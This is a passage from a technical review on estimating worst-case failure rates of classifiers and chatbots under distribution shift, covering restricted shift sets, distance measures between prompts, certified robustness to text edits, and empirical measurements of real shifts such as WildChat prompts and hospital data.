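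In the hospital example, let $W$ indicate whether a prompt is a dose question, so that $\delta$ changes the share of dose questions from its original 2%. At $\delta = 0.71$ the share rises to 4%, and the approximation gives a failure rate of 0.19% when the true rate is 0.20%. At $\delta = 2.51$ the share rises to 20%, and the approximation gives 0.64% when the true rate is 1.0%. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on the error that depends on the squared length of $\delta$ and on how much the second derivatives change as the shift grows from zero to $\delta$. The approximation itself only estimates the worst case and can be too low.

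Their main experiment used a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They generated the images with a model that takes attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick as inputs, so they could generate images under any shift and measure the true accuracy. They used 31 parameters, one for each combination of an attribute and the values of the attributes that influence it, and limited the length of the parameter vector to 2.

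Over 100 simulations, the worst shifts found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. The approximation predicted 86.3%. In one typical shift, baldness among older women rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and lipstick use among young women fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random shifts of the same length reduced accuracy as much. With a length limit of 8, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average, so the choice of limit still matters.

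Thams and colleagues also searched for the worst shift by directly reweighting the test data. This took about 200 times as long and found less damaging shifts, under which the true accuracy was 88.9%. The estimated accuracy was only 82.1%, probably because the search tended to select shifts for which large weights on a few images distorted the estimate.

### When the excluded shift occurs

A restriction lowers the bound by excluding some shifts, and the shift that occurs may be one of them. Suppose the three user groups keep their shares, but the third begins to ask harder questions and its failure rate rises from 4% to 15%. The overall failure rate becomes 1.67%, well above the bound of 1.17% for changes in shares alone. The KL divergence of this shift can be as small as 0.0095 nats, less than a tenth of the radius, so the full ball covers it.

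Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen parameters miss an important real change, the result may be "overly optimistic and misleading". Their face experiment varied how attributes relate to one another, but not how a face with given attributes looks in an image. A change of camera would therefore fall outside their set of shifts, however large the limit on the parameters.

Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, calculate how much the worst-case risk in a Wasserstein ball falls when they restrict how the data can shift. Their inputs are tables, such as a day's electricity demand by region and hour. They allow each table to move only along a few patterns common to all days, such as higher evening demand in certain regions. The excluded risk is the worst-case risk with unrestricted movements minus the worst-case risk with movements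 limited to these patterns. It is zero if the most harmful unrestricted movements already follow the allowed patterns.

Zhu and colleagues show that the patterns needed to preserve the worst case depend on the loss and the size of the shift. These may not be the patterns that vary most in past data, so a developer who chooses patterns from history alone could exclude the most harmful ones. The theory requires a loss that changes continuously with the input, so it doesn't apply to yes/no failures. The same subtraction in the three-group example gives an excluded risk of 5.3 percentage points, but this number doesn't measure how likely the excluded shifts are.

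### The worst shift for a decision

A worst case for accuracy can also mislead if people use the predictions to make a joint decision. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency room with a limited supply of a treatment and two types of patient. The first type has outcomes that are hard to predict but almost never needs the treatment. The second type has outcomes that are easier to predict, but its needs vary widely. An adversary that targets accuracy fills the room with the first type, for whom every allocation is about equally good. The second type makes the decision harder, because small prediction errors can send the treatment to the wrong patient.

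The loss then depends on who arrives together, so Ren and colleagues allow shifts at two levels. One divergence bound limits changes in how common each kind of day is, and another limits changes in the mix of patients within a day. They search for the worst case with an approximate algorithm that is guaranteed to reach only about 37% of the optimum. On small problems with eight people each, it always reached at least 60% of the value found by a standard solver, and usually more than 80%. The search can find harmful shifts, but it can't rule out worse ones.

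They tested the method on US census data, treating each state as a separate allocation problem. In one task, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and a decision maker used the predictions to choose a fixed number of people for assistance. For models with ordinary training, the shift that was worst for accuracy produced on average 14% of the highest allocation loss that the search found. For a measure of racial fairness in a task about unemployment, the worst shift gave more weight to some people whom the model classified correctly, because treating one group well and another badly increases the disparity. Giving those people more weight would not help an adversary that targets accuracy.

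Liu and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, call total variation, KL and Wasserstein distance "decision-blind" for a similar reason. Patients' measurements can change substantially while the best treatment for each patient stays the same, and a small change can sometimes alter the best treatment. They measure a shift by regret, the extra loss from keeping old decisions instead of choosing the best new ones. Their divergence is the lowest average regret over all ways of matching individuals in the old population to individuals in the new one. If it exceeds a manager's tolerance, the actual average regret must exceed it too. The actual regret may still be too high when the divergence is within the tolerance, because individuals may have changed less favourably than the best matching assumes.

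## Measuring distance between prompts and other texts

A Wasserstein radius of 0.01 allows changes that move the tested prompts an average distance of up to 0.01. The radius is meaningless without a definition of the distance between two prompts. Several definitions exist for text, and they differ in which prompts they count as close.

Adding one zero to "Is 5 mg of warfarin a day safe?" gives "Is 50 mg of warfarin a day safe?", which asks about a dangerous overdose of this blood thinner instead of an ordinary dose. "Is it safe to take 5 mg of warfarin every day?" looks quite different from the original but asks the same thing. A chatbot that answers yes to all three questions fails only on the 50 mg one. A ground metric meant to represent changes in wording should put the paraphrase near the original and the 50 mg question far away.

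### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. The 50 mg question is 1 edit from the original. The paraphrase is at least 15 edits away because it is 15 characters longer.

A radius measured in edits is easy to interpret, since 0.01 allows an average of one edit per 100 prompts. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so an adversary with radius $\rho$ can change at most a share $\rho$ of the prompts. The worst-case failure rate is therefore at most $p+\rho$, the same bound as for total variation. To get a smaller upper bound, a developer has to prove that many prompts are more than one edit from failure.

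*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) provides such proofs for small text classifiers. It bounds how much one edit can change the classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Dividing the margin by this bound gives a number of edits that can't change the prediction. As in other Lipschitz certificates, the bound is a product of layer constants, but these constants are based on a version of edit distance that also works on sequences of vectors. Dividing each layer's output by its constant during training keeps the overall bound at 1 or below.

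Their results can be turned into Wasserstein bounds using the earlier rule that the adversary moves the inputs nearest to failure first. The next table gives these bounds for AG-News, a dataset of news topics, and for a dataset of fake news articles. The calculation leaves out sampling error and assumes that edits don't change the correct label.

| | AG-News | Fake-News |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any edit | 25.2% | 2.0% |
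| Correct, but not verified against one edit | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Verified against one edit, but not two | 24.9% | 16.0% |
| Verified against two edits | 13.9% | 75.3% |
| Worst case at radius 0.1 (total variation bound) | 35.2% (35.2%) | 10.3% (12.0%) |
| Worst case at radius 0.5 (total variation bound) | 68.2% (75.2%) | 28.4% (52.0%) |

The proofs barely help on AG-News, but they nearly halve the bound on Fake-News at the larger radius. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

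Part of the weakness on AG-News comes from the method of proof. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants of one text, 62.1% of texts kept their correct prediction, but the Lipschitz method verified only 38.8%. On a set of film reviews, the method's constrained training raised the share of verified predictions from zero to between 7% and 11%, but lowered accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%.

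These classifiers have a single convolutional layer and read one character at a time. The method is hard to extend to transformers, the architecture of current language models, because their tokenizers merge characters into longer units and a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such certificates, still describes the work as a first step for language. Certified radii for transformers can also be far too small. *WARP* (2026) computed them for two BERT-type classifiers, and in random tests the predictions first changed at 25 to 400 times the certified radius. Random tests can miss nearer failures, so the true gap may be smaller.

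Random deletion avoids the need for Lipschitz constants, as added noise does for images. Suppose a classifier deletes each token of its input with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ before reading the rest. An edit then has no effect if the edited token is deleted. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) shows that $r$ edits change the probability of any prediction by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ this is at most 0.1 per edit, so a $W_1$ shift of $\rho$ edits would raise the failure rate by at most $0.1\rho$. *AdaptDel* (2025), which also certifies classifiers by random deletion, notes that edit distance is asymmetric if it allows insertions but not deletions. The transport bounds still hold for such one-way distances, which could suit a deployment where users only add text.

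This bound also assumes that edits leave the correct answer unchanged, and the dose questions violate that assumption. If the classifier assigns probability 0.95 to "yes" on the 5 mg question, it must assign at least 0.85 to "yes" on the 50 mg question. A classifier with this certified stability must therefore fail on one of the two questions.

### How many tokens carry the meaning

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors that decide whether a request is harmful. They give each token a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one and average the detector's score over many noisy copies. They calculate how low this average could fall if someone changed $d$ tokens of the request. The calculation assumes the least favourable detector that fits the measured average, one that gives its high scores to noisy texts that the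 altered request rarely produces.

A detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each and 99% confidence per request. This radius depends on the detector being very sensitive. It flags any request whose average score across the noisy copies reaches 0.000046, equivalent to about one flagged copy in 22,000. In the configurations that Chen and colleagues rechecked, raising this threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero. They chose the threshold using harmless prompts but did not independently estimate how often the detector would flag such prompts in use.

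Chen and colleagues also estimated how many tokens someone can change before a request stops being harmful. By their annotation, the average was 2.12, so the certified radius is already close to the limit. A detector with a much larger radius would have to flag texts that no longer ask for anything harmful. When they repeated each request five times in one prompt, the average rose to 14.60, although the prompt still asked for the same thing. Token distance therefore depends heavily on length, and they suggest that future certificates may need distances that better reflect meaning.

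To bound the share of harmful requests missed after a distribution shift, a developer would need to know the share of requests certified at each radius, not just the average radius.

### Moving words

Word mover's distance represents each text as a cloud of word vectors, in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. The distance between two texts is the Wasserstein distance between their clouds. Here, that distance would serve as the ground metric for a second Wasserstein distance, between distributions of prompts.

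A distance of 1 means that words move by 1 on average. Changing 5 to 50 affects one word in eight, so if the vectors for the two numbers are 0.4 apart, the questions are at most 0.05 apart. In a prompt of 200 words, the same change would produce a distance of at most 0.002. If each word has a fixed vector, word order has no effect, so "Is drug A safer than drug B?" is at distance zero from "Is drug B safer than drug A?"

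*Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (Ding, Hu and Fan, 2026) replaces fixed word vectors with a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token. These vectors depend on context, so they can reflect word order. Ding and colleagues compare several answers to the same prompt and treat a high average transport cost between them as a sign that the model is making things up. They do not certify a failure rate. One of their lemmas shows that if one of $m$ token vectors moves by $\delta$ and the others stay in place, the $W_2$ distance is at most $\delta/\sqrt m$, so the bound shrinks as the text gets longer. In a real model, changing one word usually changes the vectors of later words too, so the distance can be larger.

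The distance to a known failing prompt is easy to compute this way. But the nearest failing prompt could be any text, so a search may miss it and overstate the distance to failure.

### Sentence embeddings and collisions

A sentence encoder turns a text into one vector, called an embedding. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with "may be available" and one with "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, while the similarity between one of them and its negation is 0.98. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of 0.28 and 0.20, so reversing the meaning moves the embedding less than adding two harmless words does.

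*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to encoders learning what a word means from the words around it. A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. That paper and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) both propose ways to make encoders more sensitive to negation.

If a harmless prompt and a failing prompt have nearly the same embedding, moving probability from one to the other adds very little to the Wasserstein distance. Suppose 2% of prompts are dose questions that the chatbot answers correctly, and each is 0.01 from a question on which it fails. Moving all of that probability to the failing questions gives a distance of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so even a radius that small raises the worst-case failure rate by two percentage points. The bound is still valid, but a developer would need an extremely small radius to keep it low.

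*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) defines its Wasserstein balls with a pseudometric, which allows different points to be at distance zero. These exact collisions can raise the worst-case failure rate even at radius zero, because the ball can then contain distributions with very different failure rates.

Conversely, most points in embedding space match no text, because the space is continuous and there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. An adversary that can choose any vector may find vectors that cause failures but match no prompt a user could type, which makes the bound looser than necessary. A search for failures may also find only such vectors, and then it doesn't give a valid lower bound on the worst-case failure rate for real prompts.

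A chatbot can also behave differently on two prompts with close embeddings, because it takes in a prompt's tokens, not the prompt's sentence embedding. A guarantee based on embeddings suits a retrieval system better, which uses them to choose documents.

### Testing an encoder for selective sensitivity

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes testing whether an encoder moves little when the wording changes and far when the meaning changes. For each text $x$, the user lists a finite set $G_{\text{inv}}(x)$ of edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms, and a finite set $G_{\text{sig}}(x)$ of edits that alter it, such as negations and changed quantities. With $E$ for the encoder, the test compares

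$$R_{\text{inv}}^2 = \max_{x'\in G_{\text{inv}}(x)} \lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert^2, \qquad R_{\text{sig}}^2 = \min_{x'\in G_{\text{sig}}(x)} \lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert^2.$$

The encoder passes on $x$ if the gap $\Delta^2 = R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2$ is positive, which means every listed change of meaning moves the embedding further than every listed paraphrase. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would be perfectly stable under paraphrase but would fail because its gap would be zero.

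Koomullil tested two encoders on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 altered versions of each question, and three other language models checked them. A second experiment used 64 paragraphs with a median length of about 110 tokens.

| | text-embedding-3-large | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions with a positive gap | 29.7% | 19.6% |
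| Long paragraphs with a positive gap | 100% | 98.4% |

The results on short questions depended strongly on the type of edit. With text-embedding-3-large, the gap was positive for 96.7% of questions when the paraphrases changed only details such as spacing and punctuation and the altered versions named a different entity. It was positive for 86.5% when paraphrases with the same minor changes were compared with negations, but for only 45.0% when full paraphrases were compared with versions that changed a single attribute, such as a number or date. The warfarin example belongs to this hardest group, and Koomullil names clinical doses as a known limit of the method. The breakdown by edit type was not part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rates.

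Koomullil also proves that replacing a query with a listed paraphrase changes its similarity to any document by at most $R_{\text{inv}}$. Paraphrasing changed the ten documents a retrieval system returned in 81% to 85% of cases for short questions and 63% to 73% for long paragraphs, but this limit was too loose to predict which paraphrases would do so.

A positive gap is evidence that a ground metric follows meaning. If the limit on how far each prompt may move is set between $R_{\text{inv}}$ and $R_{\text{sig}}$, a prompt can reach all of its listed paraphrases and none of the listed edits that change its meaning. But the test covers only 40 edits per text, and an unlisted failing prompt may be closer than any of them, so the gap doesn't give a lower bound on the distance to the failure set.

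### A model's hidden states

A developer could instead measure distance between the chatbot's hidden states at the last token of each prompt. Exact collisions, where different prompts produce the same state, seem to be very rare. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found none in any model or layer it tested, although some pairs of prompts had highly similar states. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on texts from film reviews and web pages, and found no collisions until the hidden states were rounded to 4 bits, which produced a few.

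A very small distance between hidden states harms the bound nearly as much as an exact collision, so von Strauss also measured how far the hidden state moves per changed token. If it always moved by at least $\alpha$ per token, a prompt $k$ tokens from failure would be at least $\alpha k$ away in hidden-state space. The estimates of $\alpha$ fell as prompts grew longer. They also come from randomly chosen pairs of texts, which normally differ in most positions, so they are weak evidence about two prompts that differ by one digit.

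Hidden states are more closely tied to behaviour than sentence embeddings are. The model calculates its next-token probabilities from the last state in its final layer, so nearby states there give similar probabilities, but the rest of the response also depends on the states at earlier positions. If the model answers the 5 mg and 50 mg questions in the same way, their states may be close because the model fails to distinguish them.

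The unit of distance has no meaning outside the model. Von Strauss found that distances tend to grow from layer to layer as the vectors get longer, so anyone who states a radius must also specify the layer and any rescaling. After a model update, the developer would have to measure the distances and choose the radius again.

### Scores in place of texts

No published Wasserstein certificate appears to cover a language model's failure rate over a distribution of prompts. *Concave Certificates* (2026) describes two main ways to bound risk over a Wasserstein ball, one using Lipschitz constants and the other using gradients. Discrete text has no gradients, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the ordinary Lipschitz constant doesn't directly apply to it. The closest work on language models uses either an f-divergence ball, as Li does, or a Wasserstein ball in a feature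 space, as *Bigger Is Safer* does. Measurements of real shifts don't supply a Wasserstein radius if they use another scale, such as the MAUVE similarity scores in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026).

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures distance between scores instead of texts. Its method trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The preference gap $\xi$ is the reward the model implicitly assigns to the preferred response minus the reward it assigns to the other, so a positive gap means the model ranks the pair correctly. Each gap is a single number, and the ground metric is the absolute difference between two gaps.

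Their training loss is $\ell(\xi) = \ln(1+e^{-\xi})$, whose slope is never steeper than 1. The worst case over a $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $N$ observed gaps is then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\xi_i) + \varepsilon.$$

As with the unbounded score in the earlier example, the adversary approaches this value by moving a small amount of probability very far, in this case to very negative gaps.

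The same ball would make a failure rate easy to bound. If a pair fails when its gap is zero or below, a pair with a positive gap $\xi$ lies $\xi$ from failure, so no search or verifier is needed. Suppose 1% of pairs fail, 2% have a gap of 0.5, and the rest have larger gaps. At a radius of 0.01, the adversary can move all the gaps of 0.5 to zero, so the worst-case failure rate is 3%.

Chu and colleagues also state that their method's regret, its shortfall from the best possible model, is at most $2\varepsilon$ anywhere in the ball. But they define a model's performance as the average of $-\ell(\xi)$ over a distribution of gaps. For any given distribution, this average is the same for every model, so the regret is always zero. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer their method to ordinary training.

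When distance is measured between scores, the radius no longer describes a change in prompts. Two unrelated prompts with the same gap are identical to the adversary, and a radius of 0.01 doesn't indicate which new users or topics the bound covers. A single edit could also change the gap a lot, for example if adding a zero to the dose question lowers it from 3 to −3. Converting a shift in text into a shift in scores would therefore require a limit on how much an edit can change the gap, which is the same Lipschitz constant that is missing for chatbots. A developer with labelled pairs from deployment could measure the shift in gaps directly, but could also use those pairs to count the failures.

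## How large real shifts are

To measure a real shift, a developer compares a sample of test inputs with a sample of deployment inputs. Almost no long prompt appears in both samples, so the developer can't divide a prompt's frequency in one by its frequency in the other. Instead, developers usually train a classifier, sort the inputs into clusters or match inputs across the two samples, and each method has its own bias.

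### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

When the two samples are equally large, a classifier's odds that an input $x$ came from deployment estimate the probability ratio at that input, $\hat r(x)$. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) estimates the KL divergence by averaging $\ln \hat r$ over held-out deployment inputs. With a logistic classifier, the raw output is already $\ln \hat r$ (*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, 2025). In the hospital example, an ideal classifier would give dose questions a 0.20/0.22, or 0.91, probability of coming from deployment, and other prompts 0.80/1.78, or 0.45. The ratios are then 10 and 0.82, and the average log ratio over deployment inputs is 0.298 nats, the true KL divergence.

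A classifier that overlooks real differences makes the estimate too low. An overconfident one can make it too high, but a correction removes this second error. For any estimated ratio,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln \hat r] - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[\hat r],$$

so with the last term subtracted, only sampling error can push the result above the true divergence. Some studies also limit the classifier's output. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, compared patients from 12 intensive-care hospitals and kept all probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability. No estimate can then exceed $\ln 99$, or 4.6 nats, even if the two hospitals have no kind of patient in common.

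The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on total variation. If it classifies a share $a$ of inputs correctly, with equal numbers from each sample, total variation is at least $2a-1$, and the best possible classifier attains this bound. In the hospital example, the best possible classifier is right only 59% of the time, even though the shift multiplied the failure rate by ten.

The opposite problem is more common with texts and images, where a classifier can separate two samples almost perfectly using details that have nothing to do with failure. Suppose each input has 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, and the mean of each shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is then 5 nats and total variation is 0.89. With 10,000 such features, KL is 50 nats and total variation is almost exactly 1. The divergence estimate may be accurate, but the bound computed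 from it is vacuous even if none of the features affects failure.

In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) avoid recovering the full ratio, which they call "notoriously difficult". They reweight the test data to match chosen averages from deployment, such as the share of inputs in each of ten bins per feature, while keeping the KL divergence from the original data as small as possible. Apart from sampling error, this smallest divergence is a lower bound on the true one, because the deployment distribution matches those averages too. The bound can be very loose. In their example, one distribution is split equally between −2 and 2 and another between −1 and 1. Both have mean 0, so matching the mean requires no reweighting and the bound is zero, even though the distributions don't overlap.

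### Sorting inputs into bins or clusters

Counting is simpler if the developer first sorts the inputs into a limited number of bins. But by the data-processing inequality, merging inputs into bins can lower an f-divergence but never raise it. For example, if dose questions share a bin with side-effect questions, an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other.

Sampling error has the opposite effect. Two samples from the same distribution have different counts by chance, so the estimated divergence is positive even without a shift. For $k$ bins and $n$ inputs in each sample, the average KL estimate is then roughly $(k-1)/n$, or about 0.1 nats with 100 bins and 1,000 inputs. A developer who mistook this for a real shift would report a worst-case failure rate of 3.7% for a system with $p = 0.001$.

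To compare texts, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) convert each one to an embedding and group the embeddings from both samples into $k$ clusters (*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*). For one of their measures, the sampling error is at most of order $\sqrt{k/n} + k/n$, apart from logarithmic factors, and a suitable choice of clusters keeps the error from merging texts to order $1/k$. More clusters therefore reduce the merging error but can increase the sampling error. If a cluster contains deployment texts but no reference texts, the KL estimate is infinite. Adding a small constant to every count avoids this.

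Using a separate bin for every combination of features quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Maia Polo and colleagues shifted one feature by 0.24 standard deviations, which gives a true KL divergence of 0.029 nats, and added irrelevant features, which don't change the divergence. They used the binned total variation method with at most four features because five or more would have left fewer than two data points per bin. With four features, it detected the shift about as often as their classifier method did with 400.

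### Matching inputs directly

To estimate a Wasserstein distance, a computer matches the inputs in one sample to those in the other so that the average distance between matched inputs is as small as possible. This estimate is too high on average, because even two samples from the same distribution don't coincide. For the ten-dimensional cube discussed earlier, the estimate from two samples of 10,000 inputs would average more than 0.09 even with no shift. Repeating the calculation on two random halves of the test data shows roughly how much of an estimate is due to sampling, after adjusting for the smaller size of the halves.

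A single summary statistic, such as average prompt length, can give a lower limit on the Wasserstein distance without matching prompts between the two distributions. One edit changes a prompt's length by at most one character, so if the average grows from 200 to 260 characters, the distance is at least 60 edits. A ball that large would rarely give a useful bound, since 60 edits can turn many ordinary prompts into quite different ones.

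Pillutla and colleagues compared several distances for judging how closely machine-written text resembles human text. All the f-divergence versions gave the same ranking, but some based on optimal transport did not show the expected trends. Most language-model embeddings worked, while methods that compared strings or used no embedding did not show those trends.

### Prompts to a deployed chatbot

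*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, which Parker Seegmiller and Sarah Masud Preum published in April 2026, measures how real prompts vary between periods, users and places. Their framework, LENS, uses the opening prompts of 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided these prompts in three ways:

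- **Time:** 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts, which they call months.
- **User groups:** eight groups, defined by how early users appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Places:** nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

Seegmiller and Preum paired training data from one part with evaluation prompts from another, which gave 192 settings. They fine-tuned 81 models by training each of three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each of 27 training sets. They compared each model with an "oracle" fine-tuned from the same base on data that included the evaluation prompts' own period, group or place, but not the prompts themselves. In each setting both models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

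Their main measure of shift is MAUVE, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it once its ends are joined to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Identical distributions score 1, and lower scores mean larger shifts. The mixtures keep the score meaningful even when some prompts occur in only one distribution. The constant $c$ sets the scale. With $c = 1$, as in the formula that Pillutla and colleagues present, distributions with no overlap score 0.5. The usual software sets $c = 5$, which lowers this minimum to 0.004. The LENS averages include scores far below 0.5, so they must come from a scaled version.

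| Shift | Settings | Average MAUVE | Loses to oracle | Beats oracle | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between time periods | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Between user groups | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Between places | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random splits | 72 | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The random splits show that sampling alone explains little of the measured shift. Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts that represented the differences. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format. Heavy users often reused the same template, while lighter users asked about more varied subjects. One of the Paris prompts was in French, although the data were supposed to be only in English.

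User groups differed less than time periods by MAUVE, yet the models lost about twice as often across user groups as across time periods. Places differed far more than user groups, but the loss rate was almost the same for both. The three kinds of shift therefore ranked differently by size than by harm.

Within each kind of shift, distance was more informative. As the gap between training and evaluation periods grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise. Tokyo and California prompts had an unusually high MAUVE of 0.54, and models trained on the first and evaluated on the second lost 77% of comparisons, against 88% for places overall. But the average MAUVE for time periods was also 0.54, and models lost only 44% of comparisons there.

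Part of this difference comes from the design, because the time splits share training data while the user groups and places do not. For example, a model trained on months 0 to 2 competes with an oracle trained on months 0 to 5, so about half the oracle's data come from the same three months. Two models this similar should win about equally often. The training answers, which came from several OpenAI models, may also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the prompts. A random baseline for the loss rate, like the one for MAUVE, would have helped to separate these effects.

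A loss rate also can't replace $p$ or $Q(A)$ in the earlier formulas, because it measures how often GPT-4o preferred the other answer, not how often the model failed. A model could lose every comparison while giving only acceptable answers, or win every comparison while giving harmful ones.

MAUVE can't replace the radius either. With $c = 5$ and clusters that exactly separate dose questions from other prompts, the hospital's shift would score about 0.89. If entirely new kinds of prompt made up 18% of the total instead, total variation would still be 0.18, but MAUVE would be about 0.78. If a shift consisted only of new kinds of prompt, a score of 0.61 would correspond to new prompts making up about 28% of the total, 0.54 to 32% and 0.05 to 80%. These percentages are also the total variation distances, so the total variation bound would be above 28% in every case. Real shifts also change how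 often old kinds of prompt appear, so these conversions are only illustrative.

### The same questions in a new template

A change that affects every prompt can do serious damage or almost none. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues tried two prompt templates on Qwen3-4B, which could decline science questions when it was uncertain. They kept the threshold for declining the same, and one of the templates, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, pushed errors past a 10% budget.

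| Template | Error among answered questions | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal academic wording | 7.8% | 90% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67% |

If the template counts as part of the system, the input distribution did not change and both new templates are at distance 0. If it counts as part of the input, no full prompt from before the change can occur after it, so both are at total variation 1 and infinite KL divergence. Either way, the two templates are at the same distance, although one doubled the error budget and the other stayed within it. A Wasserstein distance could differ between them, but one based on edit counts would mostly measure how much text each template added.

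### Hospitals, credit records and reviews

Studies rarely report numerical values of KL divergence, Hellinger distance or Wasserstein distance for real shifts. They more often plot the estimates or use them to rank datasets. But a published change in one group's share of the population gives a lower bound on the f-divergence between the full distributions, because sorting people into two bins, those in the group and those outside it, cannot increase the divergence.

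In the hospitals that Shen and colleagues studied, the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%. One hospital had a mortality rate of 1.9%, compared with 5% to 10% at the others. The next table gives the smallest distances compatible with these extremes. It also includes two constructed shifts, for which the distances are exact apart from sampling error. Salem and colleagues changed the shares of hard, medium and easy science questions from one third each to 50%, 33% and 17%. Maia Polo and colleagues divided Amazon food reviews into two samples. The five ratings had shares of 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% and 28% in one sample and the same shares in reverse order in the other. The worst cases are for a system with $p = 0.001$, as in the earlier tables.

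| Shift | Total variation | Worst case | KL (nats) | Worst case | Chi-square | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions | 0.167 | 16.8% | 0.085 | 3.3% | 0.16 | 1.4% |
| Ratings in reverse order | 0.24 | 24.1% | 0.168 | 5.5% | 0.37 | 2.0% |
| Mortality from 1.9% to 10% | at least 0.081 | 8.2% | at least 0.089 | 3.4% | at least 0.35 | 2.0% |
| Black patients from 1% to 53% | at least 0.52 | 52.1% | at least 1.75 | 34.7% | at least 27 | 16.6% |

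For the two hospital rows, any ball that contains the shift has a worst case at least this high. The demographic difference alone makes the total variation and KL bounds nearly useless for most purposes, even before counting differences in age, illness or treatment. A developer who knew that only the demographic mix had changed could use the narrower sets described earlier. Choosing a radius from such measurements is a separate problem.

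These large distances predicted performance poorly. Shen and colleagues trained models on data from 1,500 patients at one hospital to predict deaths and tested them on 400 patients from another. They compared each model's AUC with that of a model trained at the test hospital, and found no significant correlation between the change in AUC and differences in demographics or mortality rates.

The best predictor of the change in AUC was a classifier's average estimated probability that training patients came from the training hospital. The correlation was −0.30, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Some of the rest is probably noise, because 400 patients at the hospital with 1.9% mortality would include only about eight deaths. Using another hospital's data sometimes raised the AUC, by 0.06 in one example.

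Estimates of this classifier score from only 50 patients had a correlation of 0.955 with estimates from 2,000. A small sample may therefore be enough to rank hospitals by similarity, even though it can't establish the size of a KL divergence. Shen and colleagues' KL estimates also average over the training hospital's patients, which gives $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$, but the formulas for the KL ball use $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$.

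### Separating changes in inputs from changes in outcomes

With labelled data from both distributions, a developer can also measure whether the outcomes changed. Maia Polo and colleagues use the chain rule for KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y} = \mathrm{KL}_X + \mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X},$$

where the last term averages the change in outcomes over deployment inputs. They estimate the other two terms with classifiers and subtract. Errors in the two estimates don't necessarily cancel, so a small difference between them is unreliable.

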